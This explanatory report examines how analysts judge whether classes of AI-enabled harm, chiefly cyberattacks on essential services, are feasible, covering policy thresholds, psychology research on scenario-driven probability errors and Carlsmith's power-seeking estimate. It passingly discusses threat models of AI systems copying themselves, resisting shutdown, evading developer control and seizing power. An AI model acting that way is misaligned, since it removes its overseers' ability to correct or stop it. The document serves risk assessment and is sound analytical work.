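# Assessing whether a class of AI-enabled harm is feasible without a detailed scenario

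## What it means to call a class of AI-enabled harm feasible

A harm is feasible in this sense if AI systems could cause it or help someone else cause it. Analysts usually assess feasibility for a class of harm, meaning a set of possible harmful events that share a type of cause or outcome, such as cyberattacks on essential services or the loss of human control over an AI system. They often have to judge feasibility before anyone can describe how such an event would unfold. Engineers who assess nuclear plants or aircraft can mostly specify in advance how the machine may fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is not the case for the most advanced AI systems, which have general-purpose capabilities and operate in open-ended environments.

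Take a concrete question: could AI systems enable cyberattacks that disable essential services, such as electricity, water or hospitals, on a large scale?

An analyst could assess whether a harm is feasible by writing an event sequence, an ordered account of the steps from a first cause to a final harm (often called a narrative scenario). For example, a criminal group gains access to a capable AI model, which finds an unknown flaw in software that many electricity companies use. The group breaks into several of those companies at once and shuts down their control systems. The operators fail to restore service for days, and hospitals run out of backup power. The analyst can check each step against what engineers and security specialists know. If every step holds up, at least one route to the harm exists, which is enough to call the harm feasible. If a step fails, perhaps because the companies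 can run their equipment by hand, the analyst has ruled out that route but learned little about the others.

To judge the class as a whole, the analyst asks what any attack of this kind would need, whoever launched it and in whatever order things happened, and then whether AI systems supply the part that used to be missing. The analyst can conclude that the harm is feasible without identifying a particular culprit or target. Concluding that it is infeasible takes more work, because the analyst must show that every known route includes some requirement that is very hard to meet, which risk analysts call a bottleneck. Part of the difficulty is that the harm is disjunctive across routes, since any one of several would be enough, even though each route is conjunctive and requires many things to all happen.

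### Possible, feasible, plausible, probable

People who argue about such harms tend to conflate four claims. The weakest is that the harm is physically possible, meaning that no law of nature forbids it. A large blackout caused by a cyberattack easily meets this standard, since computers control the switches and people can send instructions to computers.

A harm is feasible if some actor or system could bring it about under stated conditions, regardless of how likely that is. Feasibility depends largely on those conditions. What a national intelligence service can do with a large budget and years of preparation may be far out of reach for two people with a chatbot subscription, so calling a harm feasible without specifying the actor tells readers very little.

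In ordinary use, a plausible harm is one credible enough to examine (evidence theory also gives the word a formal measure). Calling a harm plausible is partly a decision about where to direct attention, so a less credible harm can reasonably qualify when the stakes are higher. Calling a harm probable is a claim about its chance of happening over some period.

A probable harm must be feasible, and a feasible harm must be physically possible, but the reverse is not true in either case. For example, a government might be able to black out a rival's cities but hold back for fear of retaliation, making the harm feasible but improbable. Plausibility is separate from these three properties, because an analyst can reasonably examine a harm before anyone has settled whether it is feasible.

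Nuclear weapons illustrate the differences between possible, feasible, plausible and probable harms. They are physically possible, since states have built them, but that doesn't show that a small group could build one with an AI model's help. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the obstacles, which include the need for extensive expertise, much of it classified, as well as fissile material, specialized equipment and ballistics. Even a model that explained the physics flawlessly would not supply the fissile material. OpenAI nonetheless continues to research the threat, and adds that nobody can fully study it outside a classified setting. The company therefore treats the harm as plausible enough to examine without having shown that it is feasible for the actors who worry people most, and its decision to research the threat doesn't imply that it thinks an attack is probable.

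### Two meanings of "scenario"

Much of the quarrel over event sequences goes back to a definition from 1981. Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick proposed that a statement of risk answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They wrote the answer as a set of triplets:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ its consequence. The risk R is the whole list, not any single number in it. This definition is still a starting point for work on AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws on it to describe AI risk as the likelihood of events combined with the severity of their outcomes.

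The formula doesn't specify how detailed a scenario must be. The scenario sᵢ could be "An AI-enabled attack cuts power to more than a million people for more than a day", which covers a huge number of possible stories, or it could be the single story about the criminal group, with its shared software and failing hospital generators.

If an analyst divides the class into N scenarios that do not overlap and together cover every case, the probability that some event in the class occurs is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N, where pᵢ is the probability of scenario i. An analyst who has written only three detailed scenarios has only three of these terms, and their sum is a lower bound that may be far below the total. A short list of broad scenarios can cover the whole class, but the probability of each is harder to tie to anything an engineer could check.

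The 1981 definition supports the demand that a risk claim come with a scenario, but only in the broad sense that an analyst has to say what can happen. The demand for a step-by-step account needs its own arguments, and people on both sides of the debate often use "scenario" for both. Touzet and colleagues use the word in the detailed sense, in which scenario building sets out initiating events and pathways to harm, with the successive steps and the logical links between them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also wants step-by-step pathways, but begins each one from a much coarser outline of hazard, event and consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, that outline is closer to a description of the class than to a step-by-step account: it runs from a model with the relevant capabilities, through the release of an agent, to mass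 injury and loss of life.

### What an assessor of the whole class asks

No standard checklist for class-level assessment exists, though the same questions keep turning up. Some come from cybersecurity, where analysts using a method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk break risk down into how often attackers try, how vulnerable the target is and how much the victim loses. Others come from complaints about what AI testing leaves out. Touzet and colleagues argue that analyses built on a model's capabilities often miss the behaviour of attackers and the particulars of their targets. Applied to attacks on essential services, the questions are roughly these:

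- Who might attempt it, and what would they gain? A gang that wants a ransom has reason to keep its victims able to pay. A state at war may want the outage itself.
- What would they have to be able to do, and what would they need to own or obtain? The comparison that matters is with the tools they would have without the AI system. Specialists call the difference uplift.
- Which of those requirements is a bottleneck? If every known route needs rare expertise in industrial control systems, the question narrows to whether a model can supply that expertise.
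- How many targets lie exposed, and do they share weaknesses? A flaw in one widely used product opens many doors. Flaws peculiar to one site open one.
- What defences stand in the way, including people who can repair the damage? Defenders can use AI systems too, so an answer from last year may not hold.
- How large could the harm become? An attack on one town's water supply and a week-long national blackout belong to the same class, and evidence that somebody could manage the small event does not carry over to the large one.

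An assessor can make progress on each question without knowing the answers to the others, and can say which one is delaying the judgement. A single story makes this slightly harder to see, because it includes an answer to all six questions, whether or not there is evidence for each.

### What OpenAI, California and the European Union ask for

Companies and lawmakers have had to specify when a class of harm deserves attention, and their criteria differ. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for choosing which capabilities to track. California enacted SB 53, a transparency law for developers of frontier models (the largest general-purpose ones), on 29 September 2025. This report uses the wording in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act. In the European Union, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the safety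 and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). That chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The drafters' statement in *AI Act Documents* describes the Code as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Document | Harm that counts | Must the assessor give a causal pathway? | In how much detail? |
|---|---|---|---|
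| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Yes, for a capability the company tracks | At least one identifiable pathway; no set number of steps |
| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | No | Not applicable; the risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
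| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks, among them cyber offence and loss of control | Yes, through scenarios and risk modelling | "State of the art" methods, which the Code does not define |

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The first, "plausible", is more definite than the everyday word: "It must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm". The others are that evaluators can measure the capability, that the harm is severe, that it is "net new", and that it is either immediate or has no feasible remedy. "Net new" is a test of feasibility, since it excludes any outcome that the same actor could already achieve, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. The last criterion excludes harms that build up slowly and that society could repair, even if they are feasible.

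OpenAI's public standard requires a causal connection between a capability and a class of harm, but apparently not a detailed scenario. Its entry for Critical, the most dangerous level of cyber capability, is an example. A model reaches that level if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI explains in about a sentence how this could lead to catastrophe. It says that someone acting alone could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure, but doesn't name a culprit or give an order of events. The threat models that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approves may well be more detailed.

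OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for areas that fall short of the criteria. It includes nuclear and radiological threats and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI still works on the threat models for these areas. In the terms used above, it finds these harms plausible enough to examine before they meet its own narrower test of plausibility.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had Critical cyber capabilities. It based this on internal evaluations and expert assessments, with no particular attack in mind. This fits a rule in the Frontier Governance Framework, under which OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. By 1 September, OpenAI had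 run more tests and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical cyber threshold.

This is substantial but partial evidence on the question about essential services. It bears on the capabilities attackers would need, and probably on how much a shortage of expertise limits them. It adds nothing on attackers' motives, how exposed power and water companies are, or how quickly services could be repaired. Touzet and colleagues make the general point that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, though many published assessments treat them as its output.

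OpenAI's criteria may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI's reason was that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in the document, much of which dates from 2023.

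California's legislators asked for less explanation and set a far lower threshold for harm. A blackout that killed 200 people would meet their threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to harm on that scale by giving expert-level assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. "Foreseeable" and "materially contribute" imply some causal link, but the act does not require anyone to trace it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, confirms that developers need only explain whether and how they assess such risks, with no particular standard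 for doing so.

SB 53's definition would cover a model that attacked a power grid on its own, but it seems to exclude an attack that a human gang directed throughout with the model as an expert assistant, because the law covers expert assistance only for weapons of mass destruction. An assessor who asked only what SB 53 requires could therefore miss a large part of the class of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

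Legislators can also set a legal test closer to probability. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts California's wording with that of New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A harm can be foreseeable and feasible well before it is probable.

OpenAI now applies both bars. In May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The newer document adopts the thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion. Its definition of cyber offence covers models that make large attacks on critical systems easier for malicious people, which includes the gang with an expert assistant.

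The European Code has the strictest requirement for pathways. In the text reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, signatories commit to identifying systemic risks through a structured process and then developing scenarios for each one. They must then analyse each risk, which includes testing the model, modelling the risk and estimating it. Chin quotes the Code's definition of risk modelling as a structured process for "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise".

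A signatory lists a class of harm before anyone has written a scenario for it, then uses scenarios to analyse a risk it has already accepted as worth analysing. It is much less clear how detailed those scenarios must be. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is. Until there is one, a developer could offer a three-step outline like Chin's for attacks on essential services, a competitor could build a model with hundreds of branches, and both could claim to have met the commitment.

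## Experiments on how stories change probability judgements

The EU Code asks developers to write scenarios, which someone must then read to judge how likely the harm is. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people make such judgements. Their experiments mostly concern elections, illnesses and car engines, but the results are relevant to any estimate that starts from a story.

### The conjunction fallacy

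For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Two events, A and B, cannot be more likely to happen together than A is to happen at all, because A happens whenever both do. This is true whether or not the events are related. Adding a detail to a scenario can therefore never raise the probability that the whole scenario comes true. A person who judges a combination of events more probable than one of its parts commits the conjunction fallacy.

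Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Judgments Of and By Representativeness*, asked 93 people without statistical training to rank four things President Reagan might do that year by likelihood. One was to provide federal support for unwed mothers, and another was to do that and also cut federal support to local governments. 68% of participants ranked the combination as more likely than support for unwed mothers alone. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to representativeness, the tendency to judge an outcome by how well it fits one's picture of the person or process behind it. Cutting support to local governments sounded like Reagan and helping unwed mothers did not, so the combination seemed moderately like him.

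Tversky and Kahneman's later paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), covers dozens of such problems and more than 3,000 participants. In the most famous one, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When asked whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist, 85% chose the second.

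Expert knowledge did little to prevent this error. The pair gave 103 hospital physicians short case descriptions, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank a list of symptoms by probability. Shortness of breath is typical in such a patient, while partial paralysis is very unusual. On average across the problems, 91% of the physicians who could compare the two options ranked a combination like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above the unusual symptom alone.

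The experiment closest to risk analysis took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric means were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion plus the suspension, so the forecasters judged the longer story more than three times as likely as the outcome it contained. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none could notice the contradiction.

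The same effect appeared in other forecasts, but the gaps were smaller. The analysts gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to that fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Students in British Columbia gave 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, but 3.1% to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil effect was modest because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

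They reached a similar conclusion from experiments with crime stories. Mentioning a motive tends to make an act seem more probable when the motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted. A scenario about an AI-enabled attack on a power grid can easily meet all three conditions, since its author's job is to supply a mechanism readers had not thought of.

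### Misreadings and frequency wording

Some psychologists doubt that these answers are errors. In conversation, someone who hears "bank teller" offered next to "bank teller and feminist" may reasonably take the first to mean a teller who isn't a feminist. Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, argued that the answer is a fallacy only if the person understood "bank teller" to include tellers who are feminists.

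Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out this reading. When they changed the statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, 57% of 75 students still rated the combination higher, a large drop from 85%, though the students also answered on a different scale. Of the 62 physicians asked how they had understood a listed symptom, 60 said they took it as one among several. The objection is also much weaker against the Istanbul result, because those forecasters had no second statement to contrast with the first.

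Wording can still remove most of the error in some problems. In one such problem, students estimated the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students wrongly gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question instead asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, the error rate dropped to 25%. It dropped to 11% among students who also estimated the number of men over 55 before estimating the overlap.

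*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) cites several later studies in which people were more accurate and consistent when working with frequencies than with probabilities. Researchers still disagree about the extent of this advantage. In 2001 Ralph Hertwig, who held that frequency wording eliminates the conjunction effect, and Kahneman, who doubted it, ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They still found the effect under some conditions, and disagreed about what those results meant.

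Frequency wording is awkward for unprecedented harms. People can easily picture a survey of 100 men, but there aren't 100 countries with advanced AI systems in which to count blackouts. Asking about the parts first, which the same experiments also tested, is easier to apply. When students first estimated the share of men over 55, the error rate fell from 65% to 31%, even with percentages. An assessor can likewise ask for the probability of each part of a scenario before asking about the whole.

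### Imagining an event

A story can also raise the judged probability of its outcome just by getting people to picture it. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American presidential election, shortly before it took place. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did.

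Carroll repeated the test with 93 undergraduates, this time asking about a college football team's season. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's record did not change. In both experiments, also having to explain the imagined event made no difference. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem likelier because people construct causal links to it. Carroll's results suggest that being easy to imagine is enough to make an event seem likelier, which fits the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

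Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported in 1982 that people who imagined an event happening to themselves, such as being arrested, came to think it more likely. They also tested whether imagining changed behaviour, by telling some householders in Arizona about the advantages of cable television and asking others to imagine enjoying them. About 47% of those who imagined this later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who were only told.

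Jurors may also respond to imaginable examples. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder defendant whose DNA matched the evidence. The defendant claimed the match was a coincidence. The results suggested that jurors gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

However, more examples do not always make an event seem more likely. *The Availability Heuristic*, by Kitzmann and Mistele, describes a 1991 experiment in which Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve times they had been assertive. The people asked for twelve considered themselves less assertive, apparently because the later examples were hard to produce. If the same holds for risk workshops, specialists who struggle to list twelve ways of losing control of an AI system could end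 up less worried than those who easily list three.

### Listing the parts of an event, and leaving some out

Probability estimates change when a story adds detail to one outcome, and they also change when an analyst divides an outcome into several possibilities.

In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation called support theory. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In their notation, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

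P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A), the support for A, is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for that description. Suppose a list of A₁ and A₂ covers exactly the same cases as A, without overlap. The theory then predicts that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Spelling out an event's parts raises its support, and judging each part separately raises the total further. In one of their experiments, Stanford students put the chance that a randomly chosen death came from natural causes at 58% on average. Other students judged the same category in three separate parts (heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes), and their average estimates added up to 73%.

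Steven Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004 that listing atypical examples can lower an estimate rather than raise it. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease, even though both phrases cover the same deaths. The direction of the effect seems to depend on whether the listed examples bring strong evidence to mind.

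In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied the opposite problem, an incomplete list. They used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers draw to break a failure down into its possible causes. Theirs listed reasons why a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem, with a last branch for all other causes. People who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures in that last branch. Other people saw a tree with three of the main branches removed. They should have raised the last branch to about 47% to cover the missing causes, but they put it at about 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to make up most of the difference.

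Edward Hirt and John Castellan objected in 1988 that part of the shortfall may come from reclassification. Someone who can't find a branch for the starter motor might count a starter fault as a battery problem. The people in the experiment would then have forgotten less than it appears. This objection is weaker for an AI risk assessment that omits an entire type of attacker, because none of the listed stories may be similar enough for people to count that attacker under it.

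### How one document can inflate a risk and hide another

Suppose a report on cyberattacks against essential services tells three vivid stories. In this invented example, each story has a true probability of 0.1% over some period, and all other routes together have a true probability of 3%, so the true total for the class is 3.3%. A reader taken with the stories might give each one 0.5%, five times too much, and give everything else 0.5%. The reader's total would be 2%, well below the true figure, even though the reader overestimated every story.

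The Istanbul experiment therefore shows that the two groups' answers cannot both be right, not that people overestimate the risk of a diplomatic crisis. The 0.47% estimate for the detailed story may have been too high, or the 0.14% estimate for the bare outcome may have been too low because the forecasters in that group didn't think of a crisis over Poland. Tversky and Kahneman leave both possibilities open. A scenario that reminds readers of a real route they had overlooked gives them a good reason to raise their estimate for the outcome, but not to judge the story more probable than the outcome.

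The pair also warned that scenarios favour some kinds of outcome over others. A plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps makes a good story. The failure of a careful plan can be just as probable, but it can come about in many ways, each unlikely, and no single story covers them all. For example, an analyst who writes out how a power company's defences would stop an attack may find the account convincing while leaving out the many small ways in which those defences could fail.

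Memory can also limit which possibilities people consider, as a short list does. Kitzmann and Mistele recount Robert Kates's 1962 work on flood risk, in which managers tended to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. Kates thought a major obstacle to preventing damage was that people could not imagine floods unlike any that had already occurred.

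### Scenario exercises with political forecasters

Most of these studies tested a single judgement in a single sitting. Philip Tetlock instead followed political experts for almost 20 years (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). According to Collins's summary of the method in *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts divided their confidence among three possible outcomes of an event, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position. They did barely better than someone who gave each outcome one chance in three. Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

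Tetlock also tested scenario planning, which its advocates hope will open closed minds. He had experts work through scenarios of the possible futures of Canada and Japan, breaking broad outcomes into more specific ones. The exercises led the experts to assign too much probability to too many futures, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%, as support theory predicts. The foxes were more susceptible than the hedgehogs, probably because they found it easier to imagine how each future might come about. The exercises did not make the experts' forecasts more accurate, and often made them worse.

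A later trial gave a more favourable result. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in a forecasting competition sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In the first year, 1,593 volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned them to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

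Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also taught them not to predict too much change or let the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%, the error that Tetlock's experts had made. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

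Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Forecasters given either kind of training were more accurate than those given none, and probability training improved accuracy more than scenario training by a small but statistically significant margin (p = 0.026).

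The table shows first-year scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Each figure is a simple average across people who worked alone, people who could see others' forecasts and people who worked in teams.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

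On these averages, scenario training reduced error by about 9% in the first week but by only 1 to 2% afterwards. Probability training reduced it by 11 to 14% throughout. Thinking up alternatives may help most when a question is new and little information has come in. But Mellers and colleagues did not test scenario training separately in each period, so the pattern could be partly chance.

The trial contradicts Tetlock's findings less directly than it seems to, because his experts elaborated particular futures, whereas the tournament's forecasters learned a general method with safeguards built in. Nobody can tell from the results whether the stories or the safeguards produced the effect. In the second year the researchers kept probability training and dropped scenario training. Chang and colleagues followed the competition for four years and found that training of less than an hour improved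 accuracy by 6 to 11%, but they too left open which parts of the training mattered most.

### What carries over to specialists judging AI harms

None of these experiments tested specialists on AI harms. But the physicians, the Istanbul forecasters and the mechanics all made the same kinds of error as students, so there is little reason to expect AI researchers or security experts to avoid them.

Statistical training seems to help mainly when people can see that one option contains the other. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% made the error when they rated "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" directly. But Tversky and Kahneman found that 85% of doctoral students in decision science got the Linda problem wrong when the two options were scattered through a longer list. A specialist who reads a single AI scenario normally doesn't have a less detailed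 version to compare it with.

The size of the errors is much less likely to carry over to AI forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke mistakes, and noted that the results don't show how common such mistakes are elsewhere. The threefold difference in the Istanbul forecasters' answers therefore doesn't justify dividing an AI forecast by three.

Specialists in AI harms also lack some of the help that forecasters in the tournament had. Those forecasters could learn from their scores, but nobody gets regular scores on predictions of catastrophe. Probability training relies on finding similar past events, which is hard when the harm has no close precedent. Even where precedents exist, they can mislead. One tournament question asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters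 began at roughly 20%, the historical rate, and gradually lowered their estimates. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, which made the answer yes. Teams with training averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

The findings cast less doubt on judgements of feasibility than on judgements of probability. Someone who overestimates the chance of a particular attack may still be right that it could happen. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can be useful for establishing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way of assessing its probability. A vivid scenario could still lead a reader to overlook a weak step, so each step needs its own evidence.

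Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recommends checking a forecast by taking each detail separately and asking how anyone knows it (*Burdensome Details*, on the website Read the Sequences). His example is a story in which China rejects an arms-control agreement on nanotechnology and an arms race follows. If nobody can say why it would be China, the author can replace "China" with "some country", which makes the claim more probable and leaves the rest of the story for readers to examine.

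## Arguments for and against describing a sequence of events

Replacing "China" with "some country" makes a forecast more likely to be true, but an author can keep generalizing until the claim is too vague to test. Some critics think parts of AI safety research have reached that point. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, complain that researchers mostly discuss the loss of control over AI in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms", meaning that these researchers reason from the nature of intelligence and say little about particular machines.

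The pair's examples include Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligent system would pursue its own goals regardless of human welfare unless its designers gave it human values, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that such a system could outsmart any attempt to contain it. The pair think these arguments show that a catastrophe is conceivable but do not explain how an AI system's bad goals would lead to large-scale damage. The arguments give governments little guidance, and a reader might even conclude that it is safe to wait for clearer signs of danger.

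Dubber and Lazar instead use a sequence of events, a seven-stage model of cyberattacks that security analysts already use, and look for existing AI tools that can perform each stage. They find tools for every stage except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do with the access gained. For that stage they can cite only early planning systems and success in constrained contests, and they call a reliable autonomous version only a possibility.

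The main advantage of describing a sequence is that readers can see which step to doubt and what test might settle it. They can also spot an assumption that a shorter claim would hide, that tools that work separately will work together. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that nobody had yet solved this integration problem, though they consider it much easier than building a superintelligence.

Defenders of the abstract arguments can reply that a novice can be sure of losing to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen without predicting any of his moves. Abstract arguments can also inform policy. Bostrom's argument implies that developers need strong control measures before anyone builds a superintelligence. That is a recommendation about timing, though it doesn't help a power company decide what equipment to buy.

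### Multiplying steps and combining routes

Adding detail has a cost, because each detail can be wrong. Suppose a route to some harm has ten required steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. Every step is likely, yet the story as a whole probably won't come true.

Now suppose there are ten routes to the same harm, each with a 5% chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

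1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.401

or about 40%. If they stand or fall together, the chance is only 5%, because ten routes that always succeed or fail together are no better than one.

Real routes are usually somewhere in between. Imagine ten ways of attacking essential services, all of which need an AI model that can supply rare expertise in industrial control systems. Say there is a 20% chance that such a model exists, and that each route has a 25% chance of working if it does and no chance if it doesn't. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is

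0.2 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰) ≈ 0.189

or about 19%. An eleventh route of the same kind would add less than half a percentage point. Finding out whether the model exists would change the answer to either zero or about 94%, so an assessor with limited time should investigate the shared requirement before writing more stories.

Dependence between steps can instead raise the chance that a whole chain succeeds. The 11% figure is right only if each 80% estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If an analyst judged each step in isolation, and an attacker skilled enough for one step would probably manage the rest, the true chance of completing them all could be as high as 80%.

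### Carlsmith's estimate and the multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known dispute about this arithmetic concerns *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He divided the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. As an illustration, the last column below raises his first five estimates by ten percentage points.

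| Premise | Carlsmith | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, act on their plans and understand their situation | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 75% |
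| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 12%** |

Carlsmith's premises are much broader than the steps of a story. He doesn't say which company builds the system or how it takes power, so a huge number of stories would fit them. But he still multiplies a series of estimates, so small errors in the same direction can change the result a lot. In the variation, fairly modest changes to the estimates more than double the result.

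Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can lead to a mistake that Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at a 2% chance. Trump won the nomination. According to Yudkowsky, people who make such estimates forget how much they would learn from the early stages. A candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he first appeared and should be a favourite in the sixth. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%, so every extra stage lowers the final estimate, and they overlook ways of reaching the outcome that skip a stage.

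Critics have accused Carlsmith of the same fallacy. He had warned in the report that using many premises could push the estimate down, and in 2022 he raised his own figure to more than 10%.

But breaking the question into stages can still produce a high answer. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the report and used the same six premises to reach about 77%. The stages made it easier to see where the two men disagreed, mainly over how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power and whether the systems' failures would grow into a permanent loss of human control.

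Silver's article is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a single outcome can't show that a 2% estimate was wrong. The fallacy can exaggerate danger as well as hide it. Someone who listed ten things that must all go right for humanity to keep control of AI, and gave each an 80% chance, would estimate about an 11% chance of keeping control. The charge is a good reason to check each conditional estimate and look for missing routes, but it doesn't show by itself that Carlsmith's figure was too low.

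### Writing stories to fill gaps in the list

Any list of scenarios can omit routes to harm, since analysts can't include one that has never occurred to them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts should therefore write many more stories, and do so systematically. Otherwise, they say, analysts will face what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. They will tend to assume that the past contains the worst that can happen, as did the managers who planned only for floods they had already seen.

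Their model is an existing American exercise in which insurers must estimate their losses from an invented terrorist attack. One version describes a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday.

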